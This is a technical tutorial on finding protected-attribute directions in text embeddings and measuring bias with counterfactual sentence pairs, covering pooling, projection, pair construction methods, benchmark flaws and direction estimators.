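# Finding protected-attribute directions in text embeddings and measuring bias with counterfactual sentence pairs

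## What is being measured: embeddings, protected attributes and counterfactual pairs

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word, sentence or document. Texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together, so a computer can search, sort and classify documents by doing arithmetic on the numbers instead of matching words. Models learn these numbers from text that people wrote, and the numbers also carry information about the people a text describes, such as their gender, race, religion or age. Personal characteristics like these are called protected attributes when decisions should not depend on them. Which characteristics are protected is a question of law and policy that has to be settled before bias is measured.

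An embedding is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, usually several hundred or several thousand. A protected attribute often corresponds to a direction in this space. For gender, texts about women might lie somewhat further along the direction than otherwise similar texts about men. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) described such a gender direction in the embeddings of single words. Finding one for whole sentences does not show that a model's outputs depend on it, though it is easy to report the finding as if it did. That dependence has to be tested separately.

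### From a text to a vector

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Because of attention, the word "doctor" has different hidden states in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", although its starting vector is the same in both.

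A text of n tokens therefore has n hidden states at every layer, and pooling is the step that reduces them to one vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a survey, write it as a weighted sum:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i and α_i is its weight. Mean pooling gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n. The alternative is to give one summary token a weight of 1 and the rest 0. In models like BERT, where attention runs in both directions, the summary token is a special marker at the start of the text. In generative models, the kind behind chatbots, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state can reflect the whole text, so these models usually use last-token pooling.

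If two sentences differ in their first word, every later hidden state in a generative model can differ too. If they differ only in their last word, all the earlier hidden states are identical, so averaging over tokens (mean pooling) dilutes the difference. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes more generally that mean pooling dilutes signals active in only a few tokens. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, strengthens such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. No method is best in every case. In that paper, last-token pooling did best at detecting environmental content in text, and max pooling did best for social and governance content.

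A dedicated embedding model has its pooling built in. In EmbeddingGemma, a typical example and a small open model from Google, text passes through 24 layers with attention in both directions, the model averages the token vectors, and two linear maps turn the average into the final 768 numbers (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*). Google trained it mainly by contrast, raising a query's similarity to a matching passage relative to its similarity to other passages. Its input should also include a short task label in front of each text, such as one for search queries. The label affects the embedding, so both texts in any comparison need the same one.

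A generative model learns to predict the next token and has no standard embedding of a text, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a pooling method. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the last token at a layer a little under halfway up, such as layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They fixed that depth in advance and then checked it against ten depths. The chosen layer's score for detecting their concepts was on average within 0.004 of the best layer's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Very early layers can be useless. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used a small Llama model's vectors to predict whether a prompt's writing style was more common among women or among men. Accuracy was at chance with the starting vectors, rose to 96% one layer later and peaked at 99% at layer 5.

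A search engine or classifier takes an embedding model's output directly as its input. A hidden state in the middle of a generative model is instead an intermediate result, and later layers may not use all the information in it.

### Projection and similarity

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with (7, 1) for "He is a doctor" and (7, 2) for "She is a doctor". Suppose also that the attribute direction, a vector of length 1 along which texts about the two groups differ, is u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product of u with an embedding h(x) is the projection of text x, and it gives the position of the text along the attribute direction:

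- "He is a doctor": 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.0
- "She is a doctor": 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.8

The change from one to the other, 0.8, is the paired shift. The embeddings themselves lie 1.0 apart, so u accounts for most of the difference between the sentences.

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two texts are, divides the dot product of two embeddings by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

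The cosine similarity of the two doctor sentences is 51 / (√50 × √53), or about 0.99, yet their positions along u clearly differ. High similarity within a pair is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the attribute.

Cosine similarity also ignores length. Doubling an embedding doubles its projection onto a direction but leaves its cosine with that direction unchanged. Hidden states differ greatly in size between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the variance per dimension among texts of the same class and found about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. A paired shift of 0.8 would be very large in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model, so raw shifts need to be rescaled by the spread of the projections before they can be compared between models.

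### Counterfactual pairs and counterfactual fairness

A counterfactual pair is two texts meant to be identical except for the protected attribute they express, such as "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight." *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a classifier for toxic comments rated the first sentence 98% likely to be toxic and the second 2%. The output gap is the change in a model's score, ranking or decision between the two texts, which here is 96 percentage points.

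*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a pair formally, using a template T that combines content C with an expression of the attribute. The pair is T(C, a) and T(C, a′), where a and a′ are two values of the attribute and everything else is held fixed. A pronoun, noun, name or outright statement can express the attribute. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a test of recommender systems, inserts "The user is a woman." or "The user is a man." at the same place in the prompt and keeps the user's listed preferences the same. The words "meant to be" matter in the definition because a difference in output may not come from the attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026) observes that the well-known pair benchmarks tacitly attribute any difference to the attribute, although models also react to harmless rephrasing.

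The idea behind these pairs comes from a definition of fairness for individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. As a formula, for every outcome y and every alternative group a′:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

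Here a is the person's actual group, x is everything else recorded about them, U is the unobserved background factors, and Ŷ is the prediction. The subscript on Ŷ means setting the protected attribute to that value and letting everything it causes change with it. Both sides condition on x and a because both concern the same person. To evaluate the right-hand side, we infer U from x and a, switch the attribute to a′, and recompute the rest from a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how the variables influence one another.

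The red-car example shows why the definition of counterfactual fairness needs a causal model. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer who prices by car colour overcharges that group, even without using race. Changing a driver's race in the causal model changes the likely colour of the car, which changes the price, so the pricing rule fails the definition.

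Swapping a word in a sentence is a much smaller intervention. Garg and colleagues say explicitly that they change identity words in a text, not the identities of people. Changing "he" to "she" in a résumé leaves the sports club, the career break and the writing style as they were, though some of these might well have been different had the applicant been a woman. A model can therefore pass a word-swap test and still fail Kusner's definition. For example, one remedy that Garg and colleagues tried replaces every identity word on a list with the same placeholder. This brings the output gap for those words to zero by construction, but they warn that the classifier may still discriminate through other signals in the text. The advantage of a word swap is that anyone can do it without having to defend a causal model of race or gender.

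### Encoding, dependence and harm

An embedding encodes an attribute if someone can read the attribute from it. The usual tool for checking this is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the attribute from embeddings. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) opens with the doctor sentences as an example of an easy case. Hai and Li used 340 sentence pairs for each of gender, race, religion and age, and probes separated the two groups perfectly in all six models they tried.

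That result does not measure bias, because the two doctor sentences state different facts. A model that gave them the same embedding would lose part of their meaning and could not choose the right pronoun for the next sentence. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) separates factual gender, as in "woman" and "she", from stereotyped gender, as in "nurse" and "she", and found the two badly entangled inside Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotyped predictions also sharply reduced the models' ability to get factual gender right, and some bias benchmarks did not detect the damage. Some work still defines bias as encoding. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) counts a model as biased at a layer if gender is significantly easier to extract there than from an untrained copy of the same network. The stated concern is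 that a model could use the information in its decisions, which is true, but by this standard any model that understands pronouns is biased.

A system's output depends on an attribute if the score, ranking or answer changes when the attribute changes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a property must be extractable for a model to use it, but extractability doesn't guarantee use. The toy numbers above show this for a search system that scores texts by their dot product with a query. A query at (1, 0) gives both doctor sentences a score of 7, while a query at (0, 1) gives them 1 and 2. The paired shift is 0.8 in either case, but only the second query produces an output gap.

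Probes can also recover information that a trained network doesn't need for its task or that barely affects its output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on a reasoning task in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help them solve it. A probe recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder of the same design trained on ordinary sentences. Van Koevering and Field studied a closer case, telling models to sign off a letter with a typically male or female name. A probe could identify the gender of the name with 72% accuracy, yet the name had virtually no effect on the letters. Writing style did affect the replies, which were plainer and less formal when prompts had more hedges and tag questions. The contrast is only suggestive, because the probes ran on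 a small Llama model and the letters came from GPT-4, the paper's default model.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that changes a model's behaviour most when added to its hidden states. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not hold for gender or race, but it is a good reason not to assume that the direction that best detects an attribute is also the one that most affects the model's behaviour.

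We cannot tell from vectors whether dependence on a protected attribute is harmful, because some dependence is correct. A woman and a man who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different answers, but not if they ask how to fix a bicycle. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs and labelled each by whether the demographic detail affects what a correct response requires, following a policy they developed with domain experts. Garg and colleagues describe pairs where equal treatment would cause harm. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online and "That's so straight" is not, so a filter forced to score them alike would either let abuse through or block a harmless remark.

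### Where the measurements apply, and the order of work

Bolukbasi and colleagues named web search and résumé parsing as uses of word embeddings. They imagined a university directory in which computer science students' pages are identical except for the name. If male names lie closer to computing terms than female names do, a search engine that relies on the embeddings will rank John's page above Mary's. Résumé matching has the same structure, with a job advertisement as the query and applications as the documents. Classifiers that detect toxic comments or sort mail can also take embeddings as input.

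Models differ enough that a finding about one is a weak guide to the next. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, compared how strongly nine of them associated occupations with female or male words. The most female-associated occupation scored about 0.15 in Amazon's model ("secretary") and about 0.035 in AI21's ("nurse"), while Llama 2 placed every occupation on the list, "construction worker" included, closer to the female words. Whoever wants to know about a particular system has to measure that system, and the work goes in this order:

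1. Write counterfactual pairs, and check that little besides the attribute changes.
2. Estimate the attribute direction from embeddings.
3. Check on fresh texts that the direction captures the attribute and little else.
4. Measure how far the outputs depend on the direction.
5. Separate the model's own bias from dataset-level bias, the differences between groups that come from how someone put the text collection together.
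6. Work out how many texts the test needs before a finding of "no bias" means anything.
7. Judge whether the dependence matters for the decision at stake.

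## Writing the counterfactual sentence pairs

A flaw shared by many pairs can distort both the attribute direction and the bias measurement. If the texts about women are all slightly longer than their counterparts, the attribute direction will partly represent length, and length may cause some or all of the difference in outputs. Researchers make pairs by swapping words from a list, swapping names, filling templates, or asking a language model to rewrite a text. The example for all four methods is "Sarah finished her report early, and the manager thanked her."

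### Swapping words from a list

Word swapping needs a dictionary of pairs, such as she/he and woman/man, and a program that replaces each listed word with its partner. In "Sarah finished her report early, and the manager thanked her", the first "her" is possessive and should become "his", while the second is the object of a verb and should become "him". A dictionary with a single entry for "her" therefore produces either "finished him report" or "thanked his". A part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, solves this problem but leaves the name unchanged. The result is "Sarah finished his report early, and the manager thanked him", which most readers will think is about Sarah and a man whose report she finished.

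Nearly all the work goes into building the word list, since writing more sentence pairs from it takes little effort. For *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to propose 1,154 female and 1,358 male terms. They ranked the terms by frequency, checked the most frequent by hand and kept 142 word pairs. Each word had to name the group explicitly, apply only to that group and carry no stereotype, which rules out "nurse" for women. Age was harder than gender because few words apply to only one age group. For example, "parent" can describe an adult of almost any age. Only 19 words for middle age passed the check.

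Swapping words from a list can cause errors when a word has two meanings or is missing from the list. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, ran an established swapping method on short biographies, and it changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed Laura to Anthony but left "after teaching herself some Python" unchanged because the list lacked "herself".

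Other swaps produce sentences that are grammatical but false. Swapping words from a list will turn "The lady is pregnant" into "The man is pregnant". In Görge and colleagues' output, a Lutheran credit union became a Jewish one, and a news item about a Catholic school that had fired a teacher became one about a Hindu school.

Görge and colleagues measured how often this happens in ordinary text, using a 50-million-token sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia. Their plain version picked replacement words at random and checked only the part of speech. Their grammar-aware version skipped any sentence that contained a year or a word like "senator" or "war", used a language model to choose most of the replacements, and then used a model to check whether each result was grammatical and factually correct. One person judged a random sample of 100 sentences.

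| Attribute | Sentences changed, plain | Sentences changed, grammar-aware | Correct decisions, plain | Correct decisions, grammar-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38% | 16% | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 34% | 2% | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 30% | 6% | 6% | 46% |

A "correct decision" here includes rightly leaving a sentence alone. The grammar-aware version changed only 2% of the sentences for age, so much of its 78% probably comes from declining to swap, and the figure is little evidence of the quality of the pairs it did produce. Small differences are also unreliable with one judge and 100 sentences, but the drop from 40% for gender to 6% for religion under plain swapping is far too large to explain that way. Görge and colleagues suggest that gender comes up in passing, through pronouns, while writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the topic, and then the rest of the sentence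 depends on it.

Even the instructions for the grammar-aware version include bad pairs. One worked example gives "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as the counterpart of a sentence about a Buddhist monk. In another pair, presented as valid, a woman who hopes to find a celebrity boyfriend becomes one who hopes to find a celebrity girlfriend, which changes her sexual orientation but not her gender.

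### Swapping names

Replacing both the name and the pronouns gives "David finished his report early, and the manager thanked him", which can be paired with the original. Names can also signal attributes that pronouns can't, such as race. Changing only the name in the original to give "Latoya finished her report early, and the manager thanked her" suggests to most American readers that the employee is Black. The method of changing names comes from résumé audits in labour economics, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes.

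Good name lists are available for free. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) combined three published sources with US Social Security records, and from each source kept the 50 names most strongly tied to each combination of race and gender. The three lists shared few names but shifted the models' answers in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.99, so the choice between lists made this carefully hardly matters.

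A name signals several things at once. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how the names they used were perceived and found that the intended race was almost perfectly recognisable, but that perceived social class varied with it. They conclude that any gap they measure is a response to everything the name signals, not to race alone. In Germany, replacing Stefan with Mehmet changes the person's likely religion and suggests a family history of migration.

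First names also carry information about age and popularity. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. The models favoured names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, although the effect depended heavily on the sentence. Popularity had a larger effect than race, so a tester who pairs a common white name with a rare Black one may mostly be measuring the effect of rarity. It helps to match names for popularity and typical birth decade, and to use many names per group. Names are still a poor way to test for age itself. Morla and colleagues left age out because they would have had to state it in the text, which is a different kind of manipulation.

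Even a well-matched list of names only measures the response to names. Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race by a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. For each signal, they measured how the answers shifted from the answers to the same request with no signal. Averaged over tasks, the shifts for names and labels indicating the same group correlated at about 0.84. Dialect correlated with the other signals at only about 0.49. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers under some signals and less favourable answers under others. Researchers who test only names should report their result as a finding about names, and they need at least one other kind of signal to support a claim about race.

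### Filling templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[Name] finished [his/her] report early, and the manager thanked [him/her]." Its author decides which grammatical form goes in each gap, which avoids the ambiguity of "her", which can correspond to either "his" or "him". The author can also state almost any attribute in a phrase, including attributes such as age that names indicate poorly, as in the pair "Sarah, who is 61, finished her report early" and "Sarah, who is 29, finished her report early."

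Good templates take time to write, but combining them quickly produces many prompts. Tonneau and colleagues got 4,440 medical prompts by combining 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to see a doctor. Prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the 4,440 results are not independent.

The main weakness of templates is that they differ from the text the system will process in use. Many are as short as "I am a [adjective] [group]", and a model that treats groups evenly in such sentences may not do so in a cover letter. Templates are also harder to write in languages with more grammatical agreement than English, because changing one word can leave the rest of the phrase in the wrong gender. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a protocol for fairness tests written in Arabic and designed first for Iraq, therefore requires the gap in the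 template to cover the whole agreeing phrase, including its verb, predicate and pronouns. Alseelawi and Aljumaily also found that three of their own prompts included a request for "balanced descriptive terms" or something similar, so those prompts did not test the model's ordinary behaviour.

The alternative is to start from real text. CounterGen is a free, open-source tool that takes a user's own texts, makes variations by changing the protected attribute, and compares a model's outputs across them. Someone still has to read the variations and decide which are good pairs. The tool also has a website for people who don't write code. The OECD's catalogue entry *CounterGen* lists the use of text from actual deployment as its advantage over standard benchmarks. A companion module records the model's internal activations for each variation, looks for directions that separate the groups, and edits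 the model to remove them. According to CounterGen's *Usage* page, this module needs a model stored on the user's own machine, because the common commercial interfaces don't give access to activations.

### Asking a language model to rewrite

Some attributes can't be changed by swapping a single word. Dialect affects the grammar of a whole text, and religion may show only in a holiday, a garment or a dietary rule. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which nine models inferred demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details. A language model can change such signals throughout a text. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano, a small model, to translate their prompts into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker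 reviewed the translations.

The model may also reword parts of the sentence that have nothing to do with gender. Asked to make the example about a man, it might return "David wrapped up his report ahead of schedule, and his manager thanked him." This makes a bad pair with the original because the phrasing has changed throughout and "the manager" has become "his manager".

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) showcases a comment about Muslim women and headscarves that a model rewrote to be about Jewish men and yarmulkes. Substituting words from a list would not have produced this rewrite. But the model also changed women to men and added an "a" that was missing from the original, so a difference in a classifier's scores for the two comments could come from the change in religion, gender or grammar.

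Fryer and colleagues also ran an early comparison of four ways to remove references to Islam from 200 non-toxic online comments: deleting listed words, replacing them with Christian equivalents, running Polyjuice (an older program for varying sentences), and prompting LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. To pass, a rewritten comment had to be fluent, contain no reference to Islam, deserve the same toxicity label as the original, and stay reasonably close to it in meaning. Word replacement passed in 84.5% of cases, LaMDA in 62.3%, deletion in 33% and Polyjuice in 10.5%.

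Word replacement did so well on Islam partly because most words on the list had an obvious Christian counterpart. On comments that mentioned Judaism, transgender people or gay and lesbian people, the two leading methods performed similarly, at between 35% and about 50%, though word replacement was tested on only 20 comments per topic. Poor selection also lowered LaMDA's results. LaMDA produced up to 16 versions of each comment, and an automatic filter picked one. When people rejected the filter's pick, there was a plausible version further down the list about half the time.

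These figures are out of date, because current models write fluently and follow an instruction to leave the rest of the text alone much better than LaMDA did. But they still change more than they should. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), three postgraduate researchers checked edits that a language model had made to scientific papers, and found 91.3% of them plausible and 79.4% minimal. Those edits had nothing to do with demographics, but unneeded changes are probably a bigger problem than implausible text in demographic edits too.

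The model can choose replacement groups from a fixed list or more freely, and *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes failures with both approaches. A model that had to pick from a fixed list wrote "coming out as old", and one with more freedom replaced the colours of a Dutch football club with terms for education.

A workable procedure is to give the model the one attribute to change and its new value, tell it to keep everything else, and then ask for a final yes or no on whether the edit has created a contradiction. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a prompt of this form. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) adds a loop for its call transcripts that discards any version that fails a check on meaning and tries again up to three times. Counting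 changed tokens is an easy extra filter. In a medical example from *Compared to What?*, swapping the patient's gender changes one token out of 58, while rewriting the same text in a colourful style takes 222 token edits. People should still read at least a sample of the edits that pass, and for dialect or religion those people should include members of the group.

### What went wrong in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

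Crowd workers wrote the material for the two best-known collections of pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and nobody checked the pairs closely enough. StereoSet contains 16,995 items about gender, race, profession and religion, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). Each item offers a stereotyped option, one that counters the stereotype and a meaningless one, and a biased model is supposed to prefer the stereotyped option. CrowS-Pairs matches a stereotyping sentence with a nearly identical one that names another group or reverses the stereotype.

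*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that when crowd workers validated samples from both datasets, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% of the StereoSet examples. The paper concluded that CrowS-Pairs was substantially more reliable.

In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues checked such benchmarks pair by pair and found defects that the crowd had missed when approving them. Alseelawi and Aljumaily list the recurring ones as unclear constructs, incoherent pairs, "stereotypes that are not stereotypes anywhere in particular", and no statement of what a difference between the two sentences is supposed to show. Other pairs contrast a plainly true description with its opposite, or are merely offensive. A model's preference for one sentence in such a pair may be real without being evidence of stereotyping.

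These flaws are common enough to affect results. Görge and colleagues had two people apply Blodgett's categories to part of StereoSet and dropped every item that both of them faulted. This cut one subset from 336 sentences to 237, a conservative count because items faulted by only one person stayed in. CrowS-Pairs is still used nevertheless, including in Görge and colleagues' own tests of models.

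*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned both collections by following Blodgett's guidelines. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reduced each old pair to a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group (for example, emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men), then had a language model write new prompts from the resulting 1,508 triples. This removes clumsy and mismatched wording, but it can't fix a pair whose stereotype nobody holds, because the manual check tested only whether the triple was faithful to the original pair.

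The more thorough change has been to write pairs for a particular society and define in advance what makes a pair acceptable. Translated American pairs cover American categories, so KoBBQ, a Korean version of a well-known English question set, sorted every template into those to keep, those that needed a different target group, and those to remove.

### Accepting or rejecting a pair

Five checks cover most of the problems found in these collections. A pair that fails any of them needs to be rewritten or removed.

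1. **The attribute changed.** Every reference has to change, including a pronoun three sentences later and indirect signs such as a headscarf. A reader who sees only one version should be able to say which group it is about.
2. **Nothing else did.** Length, tone, spelling and facts should match, and no second attribute should come along. Alseelawi and Aljumaily had pairs that compared people from two Iraqi provinces, and some of these crossed the boundary between the Arab and Kurdish regions, so they varied ethnicity together with region.
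3. **Both versions are natural.** Somebody might plausibly have written either one. A scene that is ordinary for one group and odd for the other tests the model's reaction to oddness.
4. **Both could be true.** This excludes pregnant men, real people with the wrong gender and historical events with the wrong participants.
5. **Neither is the unmarked default.** English speakers say "transgender athletes" but rarely "cisgender athletes", they just say "athletes". As Fryer and colleagues note, a text that does say "cisgender" still brings up transgender issues.

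The fifth check is the hardest to pass. "He" and "she" pass easily because English requires one or the other. For religion, it is better to pair two groups that writers would both name, such as Muslims and Jews, than to pair Muslims with people of no stated religion. For sexual orientation or race, it can help to add a profile line that states the attribute for everyone, as *Fair on the Surface?* did for gender. Dialect pairs can't pass when the alternative is the standard language, and reports of dialect tests should include this limitation.

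Even careful authors write items that fail these checks. Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed their first 58 test items, in 25 groups, against a written checklist. The first reviewer accepted one group and sent back 24. The second reviewer, who had not seen those verdicts, accepted four, sent back 20 and rejected one. The items were drafts from before the final guidelines, so a finished set would fail less often. But some of the faults would have distorted results without anyone noticing. Five groups were counted as having an Iraqi dialect version when they held only an empty placeholder, so there were no usable dialect pairs.

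Their reviewers agreed completely on structural faults such as unfilled placeholders, so one person can check for those. They agreed only 47% of the time on whether an item sounded natural, so judging naturalness takes several native readers. The design of the review form also matters. In an early round, the second reviewer accepted nine groups while ticking boxes that marked them as failed. The rebuilt form uses yes-or-no questions and allows acceptance only if every answer is satisfactory.

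### Both directions, and a neutral version

Rewriting an existing text produces a pair with one original and one edit. If all the originals are about women, every text about a man is an edit, and no amount of data can separate the effect of gender from the effect of editing. Collecting originals about both groups and rewriting each one to be about the other group solves this problem.

Suppose that the attribute adds a to the projection of a text about a woman compared with one about a man, and that being rewritten adds e to any text. The paired shift, taken as the woman's version minus the man's, is then:

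$$\text{originals about women: } a - e \qquad\qquad \text{originals about men: } a + e$$

The average of the two results is a, the effect of the attribute. If the first set gives 0.5 and the second 0.9, the attribute accounts for 0.7 and rewriting for 0.2. Starting only from texts about women would have given 0.5. The calculation assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. If a model makes texts warmer only when it rewrites them to be about women, some of that effect remains after averaging, and such off-target changes need a separate correction.

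Originals about women and originals about men also tend to cover different subjects, so using both gives a wider range of situations. Editing in only one direction can still be the right choice. Fryer and colleagues only removed references to a minority, because they did not want a language model to generate new text about marginalised groups. In their data, every edited comment is therefore also one that no longer mentions the group, so some of the average 0.15 drop in toxicity scores after LaMDA's rewrites could be due to smoother prose. Smoother prose is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since merely deleting the words lowered scores by 0.17, although the two methods succeeded on different comments.

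Adding a third, neutral version of each sentence can reveal bias that affects both groups. In the same experiment, replacing Islam with Christianity lowered toxicity scores by only 0.08 on average, about half as much as LaMDA's more varied rewrites, many of which left religion out altogether. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats every mention of religion as somewhat toxic. Muslim and Christian pairs alone would not reveal this, because both sentences would score too high and the gap between them would be small. A neutral version is worth the extra work when the model might treat both groups badly, or when the aim is to identify which group it treats unusually. It adds little if the only aim is to estimate the direction between two groups.

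Neutral versions are hard to write. Deleting the words that reveal the attribute usually leaves an awkward sentence, and fewer than half of Fryer and colleagues' deletions were fluent. A neutral form of the example, such as "The analyst finished the report early, and the manager was grateful", differs from the original in more places than David's version does. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) instead replaces the sensitive words with a meaningless marker, repeated to keep the number of tokens the same. This keeps the two texts aligned, but it only works when identifiable words reveal the attribute, and the marker itself may cause part of any change in output.

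Leaving the signal out has a similar weakness. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the shifts away from the no-signal version were nearly the same for Black and White users given the same kind of signal, with a correlation of about 0.98. Much of the shift may therefore come from adding any such line to the prompt, regardless of its content. An uninformative line of the same form would be a better baseline.

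Wording that looks neutral may also have connotations. One of the Iraqi items described a person as "of no known tribal affiliation", which is a stigma in Iraq, and Alseelawi and Aljumaily replaced it with a positive description parallel to the others.

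## Estimating the attribute direction

Once the pairs pass the checks, several estimators can turn their embeddings into a single vector. Most of them agree on clean pairs. They disagree when the rewrites changed something besides the attribute, or when the embedding mixes the attribute with another property, as real embeddings usually do. Averaging the differences within the pairs is a sensible default, and the other estimators are easiest to understand by how they differ from it.

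### An example with three coordinates

Suppose embeddings had three coordinates, for gender, occupation and writing style. The first is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The second is +1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer. The third is positive for formal writing and negative for casual writing. A formal text about a woman who works as a nurse might be at (1, 1, 3), and its counterfactual about a man at (−1, 1, 3). The difference is (2, 0, 0). Pairs about engineers, or in casual prose, give the same difference, because occupation and style cancel. Dividing it by its length, 2, gives the attribute direction u = (1, 0, 0).

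By convention, we subtract the man's version from the woman's, so a larger projection means "further towards women". In real embeddings, gender is some combination of hundreds of unlabelled coordinates, and the estimator has to find that combination from the texts.

### Averaging the paired differences

For n pairs, with x_i the version about a woman and x_i′ the version about a man, the estimate is:

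$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i) - h(x_i')\big) = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad u = \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of the two groups. The average paired difference equals the difference between these two means. The average paired shift is larger along u than along any other unit vector.

Off-target changes that vary at random cancel in the average. If rewriting makes one text more formal by 3 and another less formal by 3, the differences are (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3), and their average is (2, 0, 0). A change that always goes the same way remains in the average. If every original is about a man, and rewriting it to be about a woman always makes it more formal by 1, the average is (2, 0, 1) and the estimated direction is off by about 27 degrees. Including an equal number of texts about women rewritten to be about men removes the error,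 because those pairs contribute differences of (2, 0, −1).

The formula also works on unpaired texts, but the direction then includes any other difference between the two collections, such as occupation if most of the nurses are women. A few extreme texts can also skew an average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) presents a version based on the Tukey median, a median for points in many dimensions, which resists outliers but takes longer to compute.

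### The leading principal component

Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction using principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. They used ten word pairs, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, in a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. One pair is not enough because words also have uses unrelated to gender. For example, "man" can be an exclamation, and a regulation can "grandfather" existing users.

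The procedure subtracts from each word vector w the midpoint μ_i of its set D_i, adds up the products, and takes the leading eigenvector of the result:

$$C = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{w \in D_i}(w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}$$

The leading component of the pair differences is the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u·d_i)², where d_i is the difference between the two embeddings in pair i. It explained most of the variance among the ten differences, far more than the leading component of ten random vectors would.

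Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested how well each pair predicted gender on its own. For the pair she/he, for example, they classified a word as female if it lay closer to "she" than to "he". The test words came from two lists suggested by crowd workers, one of words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and one of words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The test used the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often for each list.

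| Word pair | Words gendered by definition | Stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she/he | 92% | 89% |
| daughter/son | 93% | 91% |
| herself/himself | 93% | 89% |
| woman/man | 90% | 83% |
| female/male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary/John | 75% | 87% |

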